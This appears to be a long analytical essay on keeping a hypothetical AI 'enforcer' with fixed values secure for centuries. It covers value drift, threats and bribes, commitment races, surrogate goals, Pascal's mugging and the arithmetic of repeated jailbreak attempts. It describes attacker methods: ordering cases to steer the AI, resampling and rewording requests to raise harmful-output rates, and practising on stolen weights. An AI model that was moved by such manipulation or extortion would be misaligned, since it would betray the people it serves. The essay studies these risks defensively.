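Suppose an enforcer has orders to keep a prisoner in Room 2, and its plan of the prison shows three rooms in a row. A better survey shows six smaller rooms. If new Rooms 3 and 4 connect to the rest of the prison just as the old Room 2 did, the enforcer can apply the order to those two rooms. De Blanc proposes a method of roughly this kind. The AI looks for the translation between its old and new models that best preserves the effects of its actions, then uses it to translate the goal. But if the survey shows one large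 hall with partitions that the guards move every day, it isn't clear that any translation is right.

Attackers could bring on a crisis like this using only true facts. Finnveden and colleagues consider it an especially difficult source of drift, since most goals depend on concepts whose meaning can shift. They suggest three signs that an AI's values have drifted and that it hasn't simply learned something:

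- The original values were stated so clearly that any sensible listener would see that the AI's new wishes contradict them.
- Someone could give a less-informed version of the AI a short, accurate summary of what the better-informed version wants, and the less-informed version would be confident that it had broken a rule it never wanted broken.
- The AI's judgement depends on something that it agrees should be irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

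The summary in the second sign must be accurate, because a misleading one could make sound learning look like betrayal. For the third sign, the AI itself decides what should be irrelevant. Finnveden and colleagues pair each sign with a way of checking for it, such as presenting information to several copies of the AI in different orders. A cautious institution could also ban the ideas that caused trouble.

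### Who counts as a person?

Suppose a constitution says that nobody may imprison or kill a person without a trial, but doesn't define "person" because its founders had human beings in mind and saw no need to. Real constitutions have had trouble with the word. The US Constitution of 1787 counted only three fifths of enslaved people, whom it called "all other Persons". A later amendment promised "any person" the equal protection of the laws, and the Supreme Court has treated companies as persons for some purposes since the 1880s.

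Decades after the founding, two cases reach the enforcer. In one, a dying woman has had her mind copied into a computer. The copy remembers her childhood and begs the enforcer not to let anyone delete it. In the other, a company wants to switch off a chatbot that talks just as movingly. The company runs ten million identical copies and stops and restarts thousands of them every minute.

If the enforcer hears the woman's case first, it may conclude that anything that thinks and feels as a person does is a person. The chatbot seems to meet that test, so the enforcer protects it too. If it hears the chatbot's case first, it may conclude that anything its owner can copy and restart at will is not a person. The woman's copy fails that test, and someone may delete it. The enforcer hears the same facts and reasons sensibly from its precedents in both orders, but reaches opposite results.

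This is the third sign of drift, and the enforcer's opponents could exploit it by choosing which case to bring first. They could start with a small, easy case and use the precedent in a larger one, much as the Wharton researchers got more compliance by making a smaller request first. Fresh copies of the enforcer that heard the cases in different orders would disagree, which would reveal the problem but not which copies were right.

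Suppose a governor wants to imprison some rebels without trial, and argues that they are no longer human because they have computer implants in their brains. If the constitution protects everyone born to human parents, that settles the matter, because any sensible listener can see that the governor's argument contradicts it. If the constitution has no such definition, it might help to show a summary of the situation to a copy of the AI that has heard none of the arguments. The copy would probably be alarmed to read "The police are now holding 40,000 people without trial because of their implants."

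The same test could condemn changes that most people now regard as progress. James Madison, whom MacAskill imagines calling back to interpret the US Constitution, kept people in slavery. If told in a sentence that the national government had abolished slavery in every state, he might have thought it had broken the bargain he helped make. Whether the founders would want the enforcer to overrule him depends on whether they meant to preserve their own idea of what a person is or the best idea anyone could reach.

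The three signs can also miss a real manipulation. If an argument convinced every copy, in every order, and its summary satisfied a copy that hadn't heard it, the enforcer would find no sign of drift. But it couldn't determine from these tests whether it had learned something true about persons or met a false argument that works on every copy, just as a universal jailbreak works on most requests.

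The founders could try to avoid the worst mistakes by letting the enforcer widen the definition of a person but never narrow it. That would protect the rebels with implants, and perhaps the woman's copy. But if persons could vote, a company that owned ten million identical chatbots could gain ten million votes by persuading the enforcer just once that the chatbots were persons, and the enforcer could never take those votes back.

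## Can threats or bribes move an AI whose values hold?

The governor who failed to convince the enforcer that rebels with implants aren't human could threaten a city instead. He could hide a nuclear bomb among its million people and promise to set it off unless the enforcer lets him hold the rebels without trial. The enforcer might keep its values intact and still give in, because it cares about the people in the city too.

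### One city, one rule

Suppose the enforcer counts losing the city as 1,000 units of harm and the exemption from the trial rule as 50. The enforcer can't tell whether the governor is bluffing.

| Harm to the enforcer's values | The governor is bluffing | The governor means it |
|---|---|---|
| The enforcer refuses | 0 | 1,000 |
| The enforcer gives in | 50 | 50 |

If a threat would do 1,000 units of harm when carried out, and there is a 10% chance that the person making it means it, refusing does 100 units of harm on average. If giving in does 50, an enforcer that considered only this decision would give in whenever the chance was above 5%.

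After a concession, the governor still has his bomb, and every other governor has learned that threatening to use one works. Suppose each concession brings another demand of the same size, while a single refusal would end the demands. By the third demand, the total loss from giving in is 150, more than the average loss of 100 from refusing. The demands would probably grow, too. If the governor next demands that inspectors stay away from his arsenal, giving in would let him build more bombs.

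In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo describes agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats themselves. Concern for reputation usually protects them, so even such an agent won't hand its lunch money to a schoolyard bully if it expects that to invite more bullying. Kokotajlo thinks this protection can fail when the stakes are high enough. An AI built to last for centuries has more reason than most to care about its reputation, but it will also face some very high stakes.

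Accepting a bribe sets a precedent too. Suppose the enforcer wants as many people as possible to live under its constitution, and a dictator offers to bring in 50 million if no court ever tries him or his family. The enforcer gains by its own standards, and nobody has coerced it. But the next twenty dictators will ask for the same terms, and the constitution will then cover a billion more people whose rulers no court can try.

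### A reputation for refusing

Carrying out a threat also harms the person who made it. Suppose the exemption is worth 50 to the governor, and setting off the bomb would leave him 10 worse off, since he would lose his only weapon and the police would hunt him down. If he always carries out his threats, he gains on average only when the enforcer gives in more than one time in six. He would have no reason to plant the bomb if the enforcer were known to refuse nine times in ten.

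But once the bomb is in place, giving in still looks better. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. Some later decision theorists reach a similar result without any physical constraint. Under updateless decision theory, an agent chooses the best overall policy for responding to events and follows it, even when a different action looks better at the time. An enforcer that followed this theory would refuse to give in, because a policy of refusing prevents most bombs from being planted.

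An AI might be able to bind itself to a commitment more easily than a person can. Kokotajlo points out that a human usually needs something like the murder of their father to make a lifelong commitment, while an AI's code can simply be altered. The AI could then let everyone inspect its code. But a rival AI could bind itself to carry out its threats in the same way.

There is little evidence on how language models handle threats. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, used 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a person the model is deciding for. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys an advertisement. In early tests, some models seemed inclined never to give in. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend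 $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers suspect that training text contains few pointless threats, so models learn that people who make threats usually have reason to expect them to work. They tested models from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones may do better.

### Threats, warnings and bargains

An enforcer that refuses threats has to recognise them. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a threat as a harmful act that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in. By that standard, an engineer who says a dam will burst unless the enforcer pays for repairs is giving a warning, and farmers who won't sell grain for less than it costs to grow are bargaining. Baumann notes in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) that it is quite difficult to distinguish threats from mutually beneficial trade.

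Opponents can make threats harder to ignore. The governor could connect his bomb to a timer that stops only if the rebels go to prison, then destroy the controls. By the time he calls, he can no longer stop the bomb himself, so his message is an accurate warning. To treat it as a threat, the enforcer has to care how the danger arose.

If the enforcer always did the opposite of what a threat demanded, a rebel who wanted the dam to burst could threaten to bomb a city unless the enforcer repaired the dam. A better policy is for the enforcer to do whatever it would have done without the threat.

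### Who commits first

Refusing works best if the enforcer commits to it before its opponents commit to anything. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at the same moment, both die. Kokotajlo argues that the advantage of committing first gives agents a reason to commit as early as possible, before they have thought carefully.

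Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but have slightly different ideas of bullying. One thinks nobody should demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other prefers the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they are dividing 100 square miles of farmland. The first can use no more than 50, and the second can use all of it. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 33 and the second about 67, which is two thirds of what each could use. If the first AI insists on its 50 and the second on its 67, they demand 117 square miles in total, and each regards the other as the aggressor. In his story, they end up in all-out war.

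This can also happen without any disagreement about fairness. In DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, and neither can verify what the other has done until it is too late.

An enforcer's founders would make this kind of commitment when they fixed its constitution, probably before they knew what rivals it would meet. Kokotajlo says he holds his claims weakly and isn't certain that the problem is big. He hopes that an AI capable of doing much harm would be too sensible to make this mistake. A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, proposed a solution for artificial superintelligence (ASI), but its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from becoming a disaster.

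Even a well-timed policy of refusal fails against some people. A fanatic may want to destroy the city anyway, and a fool may not believe that the enforcer will refuse. Baumann adds that people who make threats might punish a victim for adopting such a policy, to discourage others from copying it. If any of them carries out the threat, the enforcer has to let the city burn, because a policy that it abandons under enough pressure won't deter the next governor.

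### Threatening something harmless

Baumann's own proposal, which he credits to a conversation with Oesterheld, is meant to make threats harmless when they do occur. The victim adopts a surrogate goal, something it didn't previously care about, in the hope that threateners will target that instead. In his example, an agent comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. A criminal who would have threatened to kill her can then threaten to make the sphere. She may still hand over her money, but if the negotiation fails, the criminal makes the sphere instead of killing her.

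An enforcer's founders could make it care as much about the bombing of a particular uninhabited island as about the bombing of a city. This wouldn't stop extortion, because the enforcer would give in to the governor as often as before, but it would reduce the damage when the enforcer refuses and the governor carries out his threat. If the enforcer cares equally about both targets, the governor has no reason to switch from the city to the island, so the founders might have to make the enforcer slightly more willing to give in over the island.

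Several problems remain open:

- **Wasted effort.** The enforcer shouldn't spend a fortune protecting the island from volcanoes. It could care about the island only when someone damages it as part of a threat, but then it has to recognise threats reliably.
- **Credibility.** People learn what an agent values by watching what it does. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, points out that an agent which never spends anything on its surrogate goal gives observers little reason to believe in it. Letting them inspect the AI's goals directly might help.
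- **Price.** If threatening an island is cheaper or less shocking than threatening a city, more people may do it. The victim may not know which threat is easier for a particular enemy, so any extra incentive it offers could be too small to work or larger than necessary.
- **Second thoughts.** Once the enforcer really cares about the island, it has a reason to remove that goal or to protect it with yet another surrogate.

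Locking in the enforcer's values would stop it from removing a surrogate goal if it had second thoughts, but the founders would have to include the goal from the start. DiGiovanni warns that if developers strictly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, it could be unable to adopt a surrogate goal after a war had killed the humans. Surrogate goals may also work only if the AI adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment.

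Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning their own money. One method used separate conversations to detect a threat to burn money, translate it into an ordinary threat, and decide how to respond to the translated threat. The other trained the model directly. Both methods made models respond to the two kinds of threat in nearly the same way, and both worked much better than simply instructing the model. When money might burn but nobody was making a threat, the first method changed the models' choices by at most 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for the trained model.

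These tests gave the model only two options, to give in or not, and paired each threat with an obvious harmless equivalent. Nobody tried to trick the step that detects threats. A governor could also want the city destroyed for its own sake, in which case a surrogate would not divert him.

### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) describes a threat that may work even if the threatener has no means of carrying it out. In the version quoted in LessWrong's *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger asks for five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

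Each extra arrow makes the number far larger. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with 7.6 trillion threes in it. Yet the number takes only a few symbols to write, so if a mind judges claims by how simple they are to describe, its doubt won't grow nearly as fast as the number of victims. Multiplying the tiny probability by the vast number then gives a huge expected loss, so the mind hands over the money.

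Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turned the threat into a bribe. The mugger tells Pascal he has heard that Pascal is committed to maximising expected utility, which is the total value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In the version in Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life for Pascal's wallet. If Pascal thinks there is a one in ten quadrillion chance that the mugger will deliver, the offer is worth a hundred happy days on average, so he should accept. A prisoner could make the same offer to an enforcer in exchange for his release.

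*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that a policy of refusing blackmail answers Yudkowsky's mugger but not Bostrom's, because Bostrom's mugger proposes a trade. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* looks for a principled reason to disregard very small probabilities, but acknowledges that the cut-off remains somewhat arbitrary. A cut-off could also be dangerous. An enforcer that ignored a one-in-a-million daily chance of a nerve-gas leak for three hundred years would be ignoring a total risk of about 10%.

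The founders could instead cap how much any outcome counts. If nothing could count as worse than losing a thousand cities, a threat with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being real would hardly matter, however many victims the mugger claimed. But the enforcer would then be indifferent between losing a thousand cities and losing ten thousand.

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) gives a version without magic, in which the mugger relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute but real chance that an everyday act will affect humanity's fate. A lobbyist could use the same reasoning on an enforcer, arguing that one tax exemption has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving the constitution a thousand years from now, and the enforcer couldn't dismiss that as absurd.

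### Rules or outcomes

A mugger can't use threats to exploit an enforcer that doesn't weigh probabilities against stakes. Suppose two enforcers guard stores of nerve gas. One follows the rule "never release nerve gas", and the other has the goal "let as little nerve gas escape as possible". A terrorist who has seized ten other stores tells each enforcer that he will open all ten unless it opens one of its own. The second enforcer opens a store because one release is better than ten. The first refuses, so a terrorist who knew it would refuse would have no reason to threaten it.

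If he asks anyway, the rule-follower may let the gas from ten stores escape to avoid releasing the gas from one. It might do as badly without a villain. In a deadly epidemic, a rule against detention without trial could stop it from quarantining anyone. Some rules also make manipulation easier. If the enforcer must evacuate any city that receives a bomb threat, anyone can force an evacuation by phoning one in.

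How an outcome-maximiser responds to threats also depends on what it cares about. If it cared only about keeping its constitution in force, it would be hard to extort and frightening to live under, because a threat to a city would mean little to it unless losing the city endangered the constitution.

The founders could combine the two approaches. The enforcer could follow absolute rules for the few acts that might cause a lasting break, such as handing over command of the army, altering the reference copy or approving a successor, and weigh outcomes for everything else. A governor with a bomb might then extort money or the release of a prisoner, but not control. The founders would have to accept that the enforcer would let a city be destroyed rather than give up command of the army. They would also have to stop governors from using many small concessions to build an army of their own.

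Outsiders also need something to threaten or bribe with. If the enforcer controlled nearly all the world's weapons and wealth, governors would find it hard to get a bomb and dictators would have little to offer. The enforcer could also refuse threats more often, since it could search for the bomb, punish whoever planted it and rebuild what they destroyed. A few people with a pathogen would still have leverage, because releasing one doesn't take an army. An enforcer that two rival countries had set up to uphold a treaty would be in a much weaker position, because both might keep their missiles and either could threaten the other's cities to make the enforcer overlook a violation.

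## Who gains as attempts accumulate over centuries?

People who fail to trick, persuade or threaten an enforcer can try again. In 1984 the Irish Republican Army (IRA) bombed the Brighton hotel where Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, was staying. She escaped, and the IRA told her in a statement, quoted in the Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document*, that "we only have to be lucky once. You will have to be lucky always." Computer security specialists often make the same point, that a defender has to stop every attempt because an attacker needs only one success. Taken literally, this would mean that somebody would eventually succeed against any enforcer.

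But the IRA never killed Thatcher, who died of a stroke in 2013. Police caught the man who hid the bomb, and he went to prison. When her party returned to Brighton, more than 1,500 police officers guarded the town, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Thatcher, IRA Trade Barbs as Tories Meet in Brighton*. The saying leaves out how likely an attempt is to work, what the attacker loses by failing, whether the defender learns from each attempt, and whether one success is enough.

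### If the odds never changed

The simplest assumption is that the chance of a lasting break is the same every year. This yearly chance is the hazard rate, $\lambda$, and the chance of lasting $T$ years is

$$S(T) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

An enforcer has a 90% chance of lasting 500 years if its hazard rate is about 0.00021 a year, or an average of one lasting break in roughly 4,750 years. A 99% chance requires an average of one in about 50,000 years, roughly ten times as long as writing has existed.

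Suppose people make a million attempts a day to manipulate the enforcer, or about 183 billion in 500 years, and each has the same independent chance of causing a lasting break. For the enforcer to keep its 90% chance of avoiding one, each attempt's chance of success can be no more than about 6 in 10 trillion. Testers of Anthropic's newer filters found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. At that rate, a million attempts a day would produce about five serious jailbreaks a day.

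The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argues in *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren't a Thing* (2026) that security claims should cover whole campaigns, not single prompts. If each attempt works with probability $p$, he estimates that a campaign of $Q$ attempts succeeds with probability of about $Qp$. This approximation is good only while $Qp$ is small. The exact probability is $1-(1-p)^Q$, so an attacker with a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000 attempts.

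The enforcer can tolerate more lapses if most are recoverable. If only one lapse in a million became a lasting break, it could lapse about four times a week and still have a 90% chance of going 500 years without one.

### Attempts are not coin tosses

If a million people send the same message to a system that always answers it the same way, they have made one attempt between them. But today's models usually choose their words partly at random, so repeating a message can help an attacker. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always picked the likeliest next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For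 Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and its mistakes add up too. If it wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, those errors alone would leave about 63% of the requests with at least one answer marked harmful. The models were also far smaller than the ones companies now defend most heavily. Still, a few tests can clearly miss behaviour that shows up after thousands.

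An enforcer could avoid this problem by deciding each request once and keeping the decision, but its opponents would then reword the request. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a thousand versions of one request might include a few that are far more likely than the rest to get a harmful answer.

The outcomes of attempts can also be correlated in a way that favours the enforcer. Suppose its founders believe there is a 90% chance that it has no flaw anyone can reach, and a 10% chance that it has one that attackers will find within twenty years. Its chance of lasting 500 years is then about 90%, nearly the same as its chance of lasting twenty, because almost all the risk comes early. Each decade without a successful attack would be evidence that the flaw isn't there.

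### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Founders would want to know the hazard rate before switching the enforcer on, but they can't run 183 billion tests for every version. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate rare failures from much smaller tests. It works because a request can be close to working even when it fails. One request might draw out a forbidden answer once in a billion tries and another once in a thousand, though both would look safe if tried once.

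The method has four steps:

1. Collect some test requests, for example 1,000.
2. Measure each request's probability of producing the forbidden answer.
3. Take the ten highest probabilities and put them on a scale where, in theory, the most dangerous requests fall on a straight line.
4. Extend the line to estimate the most dangerous request among 10,000 or 100,000.

If the riskiest of 100 requests works one time in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 works one time in a thousand, the number of zeros in the odds has halved from six to three. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 works about 3% of the time, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 18%. A developer could therefore test 1,000 requests, see no failures, and still predict from the trend that a public release would soon go wrong.

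Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 900 requests to forecast the worst among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the settings they tested, 72% were. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error.

The forecasts never covered more than a thousand times as many requests as the test. Forecasting 500 years of attempts from a million test requests would mean covering about 180,000 times as many. The forecasts also depended on later requests being of the same kind as the test requests, and on attackers not adapting. An enforcer's opponents would adapt, and many of the requests it received in its third century would concern things that didn't exist in its first.

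Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast can be badly wrong even without adaptation. If one prompt in a hundred million is unusually dangerous, a million tests will probably contain none, while ten billion real uses will contain about a hundred. When a test contains no dangerous prompts and the ordinary ones carry no information about them, no method can forecast how the model will treat them. On real users' prompts marked as toxic, the method of Jones and colleagues underestimated the worst case for all eleven models tested. In one example, which Schwarzer and Niekum chose because the error was large, the estimate was about sixty times too low.

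They propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They trained a small model, which had to keep a password secret, so that its worst failures would follow the trend extrapolated from its milder ones. On passwords not used in training, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. But they tested it only on the kinds of prompt used in training, so founders could use this method to prepare an enforcer for attacks they could produce themselves, but not for new kinds of attack invented in 2300.

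### One attacker against ten million hours

So far this report has treated the enforcer as fixed. In practice its maintainers would look for flaws and repair them, so the outcome would depend on who finds each flaw first. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) gives an example that favours the attacker. A large program has a million bugs, and a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy works for the IRA and wants to break into the British Army's computer, but he has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian works for the army and has ten million hours of testing a year.

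If there are a million bugs, each tester finds one about every 1,000 hours. Paddy finds one in his first year. Brian, with ten thousand times the resources, finds about 10,000, but that is only 1% of the total, so there is a 1% chance that Paddy's bug is among them. After ten years, the chance that Brian has found it is about 9.5%, and Paddy has found about nine more, so Brian still loses. (Anderson prints 100,000 bugs and 10% for the first year, which doesn't follow from his assumptions. The corrected figures strengthen his point.)

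But Brian loses because he runs out of time. At the same rate, he would have a 90% chance of finding any given bug within 230 years. After 500 years, fewer than 7,000 of the million bugs would remain, and Paddy's successors would find one only about every 150 years. If copies of an AI enforcer were as good at finding bugs as Brian, a million of them testing day and night could do those 500 years of work, or five billion hours, in about seven months. They could do this before the enforcer took charge of anything.

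Anderson offers three ways the defender might overcome this disadvantage. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, but then Paddy needs a hundred helpers. A single repair may remove a large class of bugs, as a new compiler might for one common kind of programming error, though the ring attacks on KataGo suggest that such a repair may be hard to find for neural networks. Or the part that has to be secure can be small enough for its makers to find every bug in it, which is one more argument for giving an enforcer a short list of prohibitions.

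### Failures become rarer with testing

Real flaws vary in how hard they are to find. Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (1999), worked out what happens when some turn up in one test out of ten and others in one out of a billion. Testers remove the common flaws early, and the rarest hardly ever do harm, so the flaws that matter most are the ones testers are just about to find. After a million tests, for example, a flaw that causes trouble once in a thousand tests has almost certainly gone, while one that causes trouble once in a trillion is probably still there.

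Write $\varepsilon$ for the chance that a random test triggers a particular flaw. The flaw survives $t$ tests with probability $e^{-\varepsilon t}$. For the large programs that Brady and colleagues had in mind, the number of flaws at each level of $\varepsilon$ is roughly proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, with a constant $k$ that depends on how flawed the program was to begin with. Adding up the harm from all of them gives

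$$\int_0^\infty \varepsilon\cdot\frac{k}{\varepsilon}\,e^{-\varepsilon t}\,d\varepsilon=\frac{k}{t}$$

The chance of failure on the next test is therefore inversely proportional to the testing already done, so ten times as much testing makes failures ten times rarer. This fits earlier measurements of IBM's mainframe operating systems, and a rule of thumb among engineers that software needs at least 10,000 hours of testing if it must run for 10,000 hours between failures.

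The formula also gives the chance that an enforcer survives, if its flaws turn up independently. Suppose its builders test it with effort $E$ and repair what they find, and attackers then spend effort $A$. The expected number of flaws the attackers find is $k\ln\frac{E+A}{E}$, so the chance that they find none is

$$\left(\frac{E}{E+A}\right)^k$$

With $k=1$, this is simply $E/(E+A)$, the builders' share of all the effort anyone ever spends.

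| Testing before launch, compared with all later attacks | Chance that attackers find no flaw, $k=1$ | The same, $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0.1% |
| 9 times as much | 90% | 35% |
| 99 times as much | 99% | 90% |

This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured $k$ for an AI's values or shown that its failures follow this pattern. But it replaces the IRA's saying with a more useful question: how much of the searching do the defenders do? For a 90% chance of withstanding 183 billion attacks with $k=1$, the builders would need to run about 1.6 trillion tests. A million copies of an AI, each running one test a minute, could finish in about three years.

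If the enforcer can recover from lapses, its odds are better still. Suppose its maintainers notice each lapse and repair the flaw behind it. Then even if attackers put in a thousand times as much effort as the builders did, they should find only about seven flaws in total (again with $k=1$), so the enforcer would have to survive only about seven lapses. Goertzel makes a similar distinction between software, where a defender who survives a breach can fix the flaw, and engineered pathogens, where nobody can undo a release and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

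Continued testing also helps a great deal. Suppose attackers spend one unit of effort a year and the builders spent 100 units before launch. If the builders then stop, the chance of getting through 500 years without a successful attack is 100/600, or 17%. If maintainers instead keep testing at 99 units a year and repair what they find, the chance is about 94%. But the founders would have to allow repairs, which would also give whoever makes them a way to change the values.

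### When repair stops working

The formula depends on there being a limited number of flaws. Old-fashioned software has a fixed amount of code with a fixed number of mistakes. It is much less clear that a neural network has a list of flaws, since every retraining changes its response to everything. The Go programs kept losing to new versions of old tricks. If an enforcer were like this, its failure rate might barely fall however long its makers tested it. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* mentions a study of ordinary software which found that repairs reduced the number of security flaws very slowly, and that people might even discover new ones at a constant rate.

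Repairs must also add no new flaws and arrive quickly. Brady and colleagues allow for imperfect repairs, and suggest that rerunning all the automatic tests after each change can catch most of the new mistakes. An enforcer's makers could rerun every recorded attack in the same way. But Anderson expects newly added code to cause most of the failures in a system that keeps growing, and a successor model is entirely new. Its makers could reuse the old tests, but they couldn't assume it would be as reliable as its predecessor. Repairs can also be slow. Anderson reports that IBM used to fix mainframe bugs the eighth time somebody reported them.

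The condition least likely to hold for centuries is that the world stays the same. Testing removes only the flaws that the tests trigger. In the model of Brady and colleagues, the number of flaws removed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests. With 1,000 flaws and $k=10$, a million tests remove about 138 flaws, and a trillion tests remove about 276. The trillion tests make failure a million times rarer than the million do, yet more than 700 flaws remain. These rarely do harm while the world stays the same, because the situations that trigger them almost never arise.

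If the world changes, some of those situations may become common. An enforcer might have passed a trillion tests about generals who command soldiers and none about generals who command drones. Brady and colleagues describe a version of Murphy's law in which testing removes as few bugs as possible while still making the program pass the tests. They say that a tester's results show almost nothing about how the program will behave for a customer who uses it differently. In their experience, a new tester often finds important bugs in a tested program quite quickly.

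An enforcer that chose the stagnation Finnveden and colleagues describe would keep its tests relevant, but one that allowed growth and new technology would have to redo much of its testing with each change.

### A lock, a cipher and a proof

A security device can resist attack for decades and then fail. In 1790 the firm of Joseph Bramah, a London locksmith, put a padlock in its shop window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could make a tool to pick it. Nobody won the prize for 61 years. Then Alfred Charles Hobbs, an American locksmith visiting London for the Great Exhibition of 1851, picked the lock after about 51 hours of work over 16 days.

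The formula with $k=1$ would have given the lock an even chance of lasting another 61 years if skill had been constant and people had tried steadily. But the decades in which nobody picked it were poor evidence that it would last, because few people with Hobbs's skill had spent 51 hours on it. The lock's reputation may have discouraged them. Bramah's customers were not much worse off, though, because a burglar doesn't get 16 days alone with a lock. Picking the lock this way was more like attacking a stolen copy of an enforcer than attacking an enforcer that is watching.

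The same thing happened to the security processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs. Anderson says they had existed for about twenty years, with little attention from outsiders, when researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. The flaws had been there all along, and many more attacks quickly followed, making the technology largely useless.

The Vigenère cipher lasted longer. Giovan Battista Bellaso described it in 1553, and it became known as "the indecipherable cipher". The sender picks a keyword, repeats it along the length of the message, and shifts each letter of the message by an amount set by the matching letter of the keyword. With a four-letter keyword, the same word can turn into four different strings of letters, so counting how often each letter appears doesn't reveal much.

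The repetition of the keyword can reveal its length. With a four-letter keyword, if "the" appears twice in the message a multiple of four letters apart, it is encrypted the same way both times. A codebreaker who sees strings repeat 20 and 28 letters apart can guess that the keyword has four letters, because four is the largest number that divides both. Every fourth letter has then been shifted by the same amount, so the codebreaker can treat the message as four easy ciphers and solve each by counting how often each letter appears. Charles Babbage worked this out around 1854 but didn't publish it. Friedrich Kasiski published a general method in 1863.

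Skilled people had solved particular Vigenère messages before Kasiski, but his method worked on nearly all of them, including old messages that somebody had kept. Three centuries of failed attempts had not revealed this weakness. The method was the equivalent of a universal jailbreak, and the only remedy was to switch to a different cipher. An enforcer whose copies all shared one weakness could also hold out for centuries and then have every copy compromised within a week.

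The one-time pad is a cipher that can't be broken, as Claude Shannon proved in a paper published in 1949. The sender combines each letter of the message with a letter from a random key as long as the message, and never uses that key again. An eavesdropper who tries every possible key will get "attack at dawn", "retreat at six" and every other message of twelve letters, with no way to tell which one is real, so more attempts, faster computers or another thousand years won't help.

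The proof holds only if the key is random, secret and used once. In the early 1940s, under wartime pressure, the Soviet Union printed tens of thousands of pages of its key material twice. American codebreakers noticed the repeats, and over the following decades they read all or part of about 3,000 Soviet messages. Shannon's theorem was still true, but the Soviet Union hadn't met its conditions. The guarantees that researchers have proved for AI agents also apply only while people meet their conditions. An enforcer without a command to open its nerve-gas store is safe only as long as nobody adds that command during three centuries of maintenance.

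### What tilts the balance

Secrecy helps the enforcer only if it slows attackers more than the enforcer's own testers. Anderson proved that hiding a system's design makes no difference in the long run if it slows both equally, because the testers then remove fewer flaws, which offsets the attackers' slower progress. If full access makes a tester 100 times as efficient as an attacker who can only send messages, and both sides work the same number of hours, the enforcer's chance in the illustration with $k=1$ rises from 50% to 99%. Founders could get part of this advantage by testing with access to the weights and internal activity, then keeping both private.

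A thief who steals the weights removes that advantage, and the chance falls back to 50%. Davies says that defences have made much less progress against attackers who can handle the weights directly, since they can remove any guardrail. Removing guardrails from a stolen copy doesn't affect the original, but the thief can practise on the copy unnoticed for as long as he likes, until he finds a message that works. He then needs only one attempt on the real enforcer. Replacing the weights regularly would limit the damage, but an enforcer with permanently fixed values is meant to avoid such changes.

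Where attackers can't practise in private, failed attempts can expose them. Suppose an attempt on the enforcer works one time in a million, and each failed attempt carries a 1% risk that the police catch the person responsible. An attacker then gets about 100 tries on average, and his chance of ever succeeding is about one in 10,000. The saying about luck assumes that he can keep trying without risk. Detection doesn't help much against many attackers, though. If 10,000 people were each willing to take that risk, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%. Detection also does little against a foreign government that the enforcer can't arrest.

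Attackers can learn from an alarm too. Hobbs also picked a Chubb lock, which jammed if someone lifted a lever too far, so that the owner would know about the attempt. He reportedly used the jamming to work out how far to lift each lever. An enforcer that explained why it refused a request would help its opponents in the same way.

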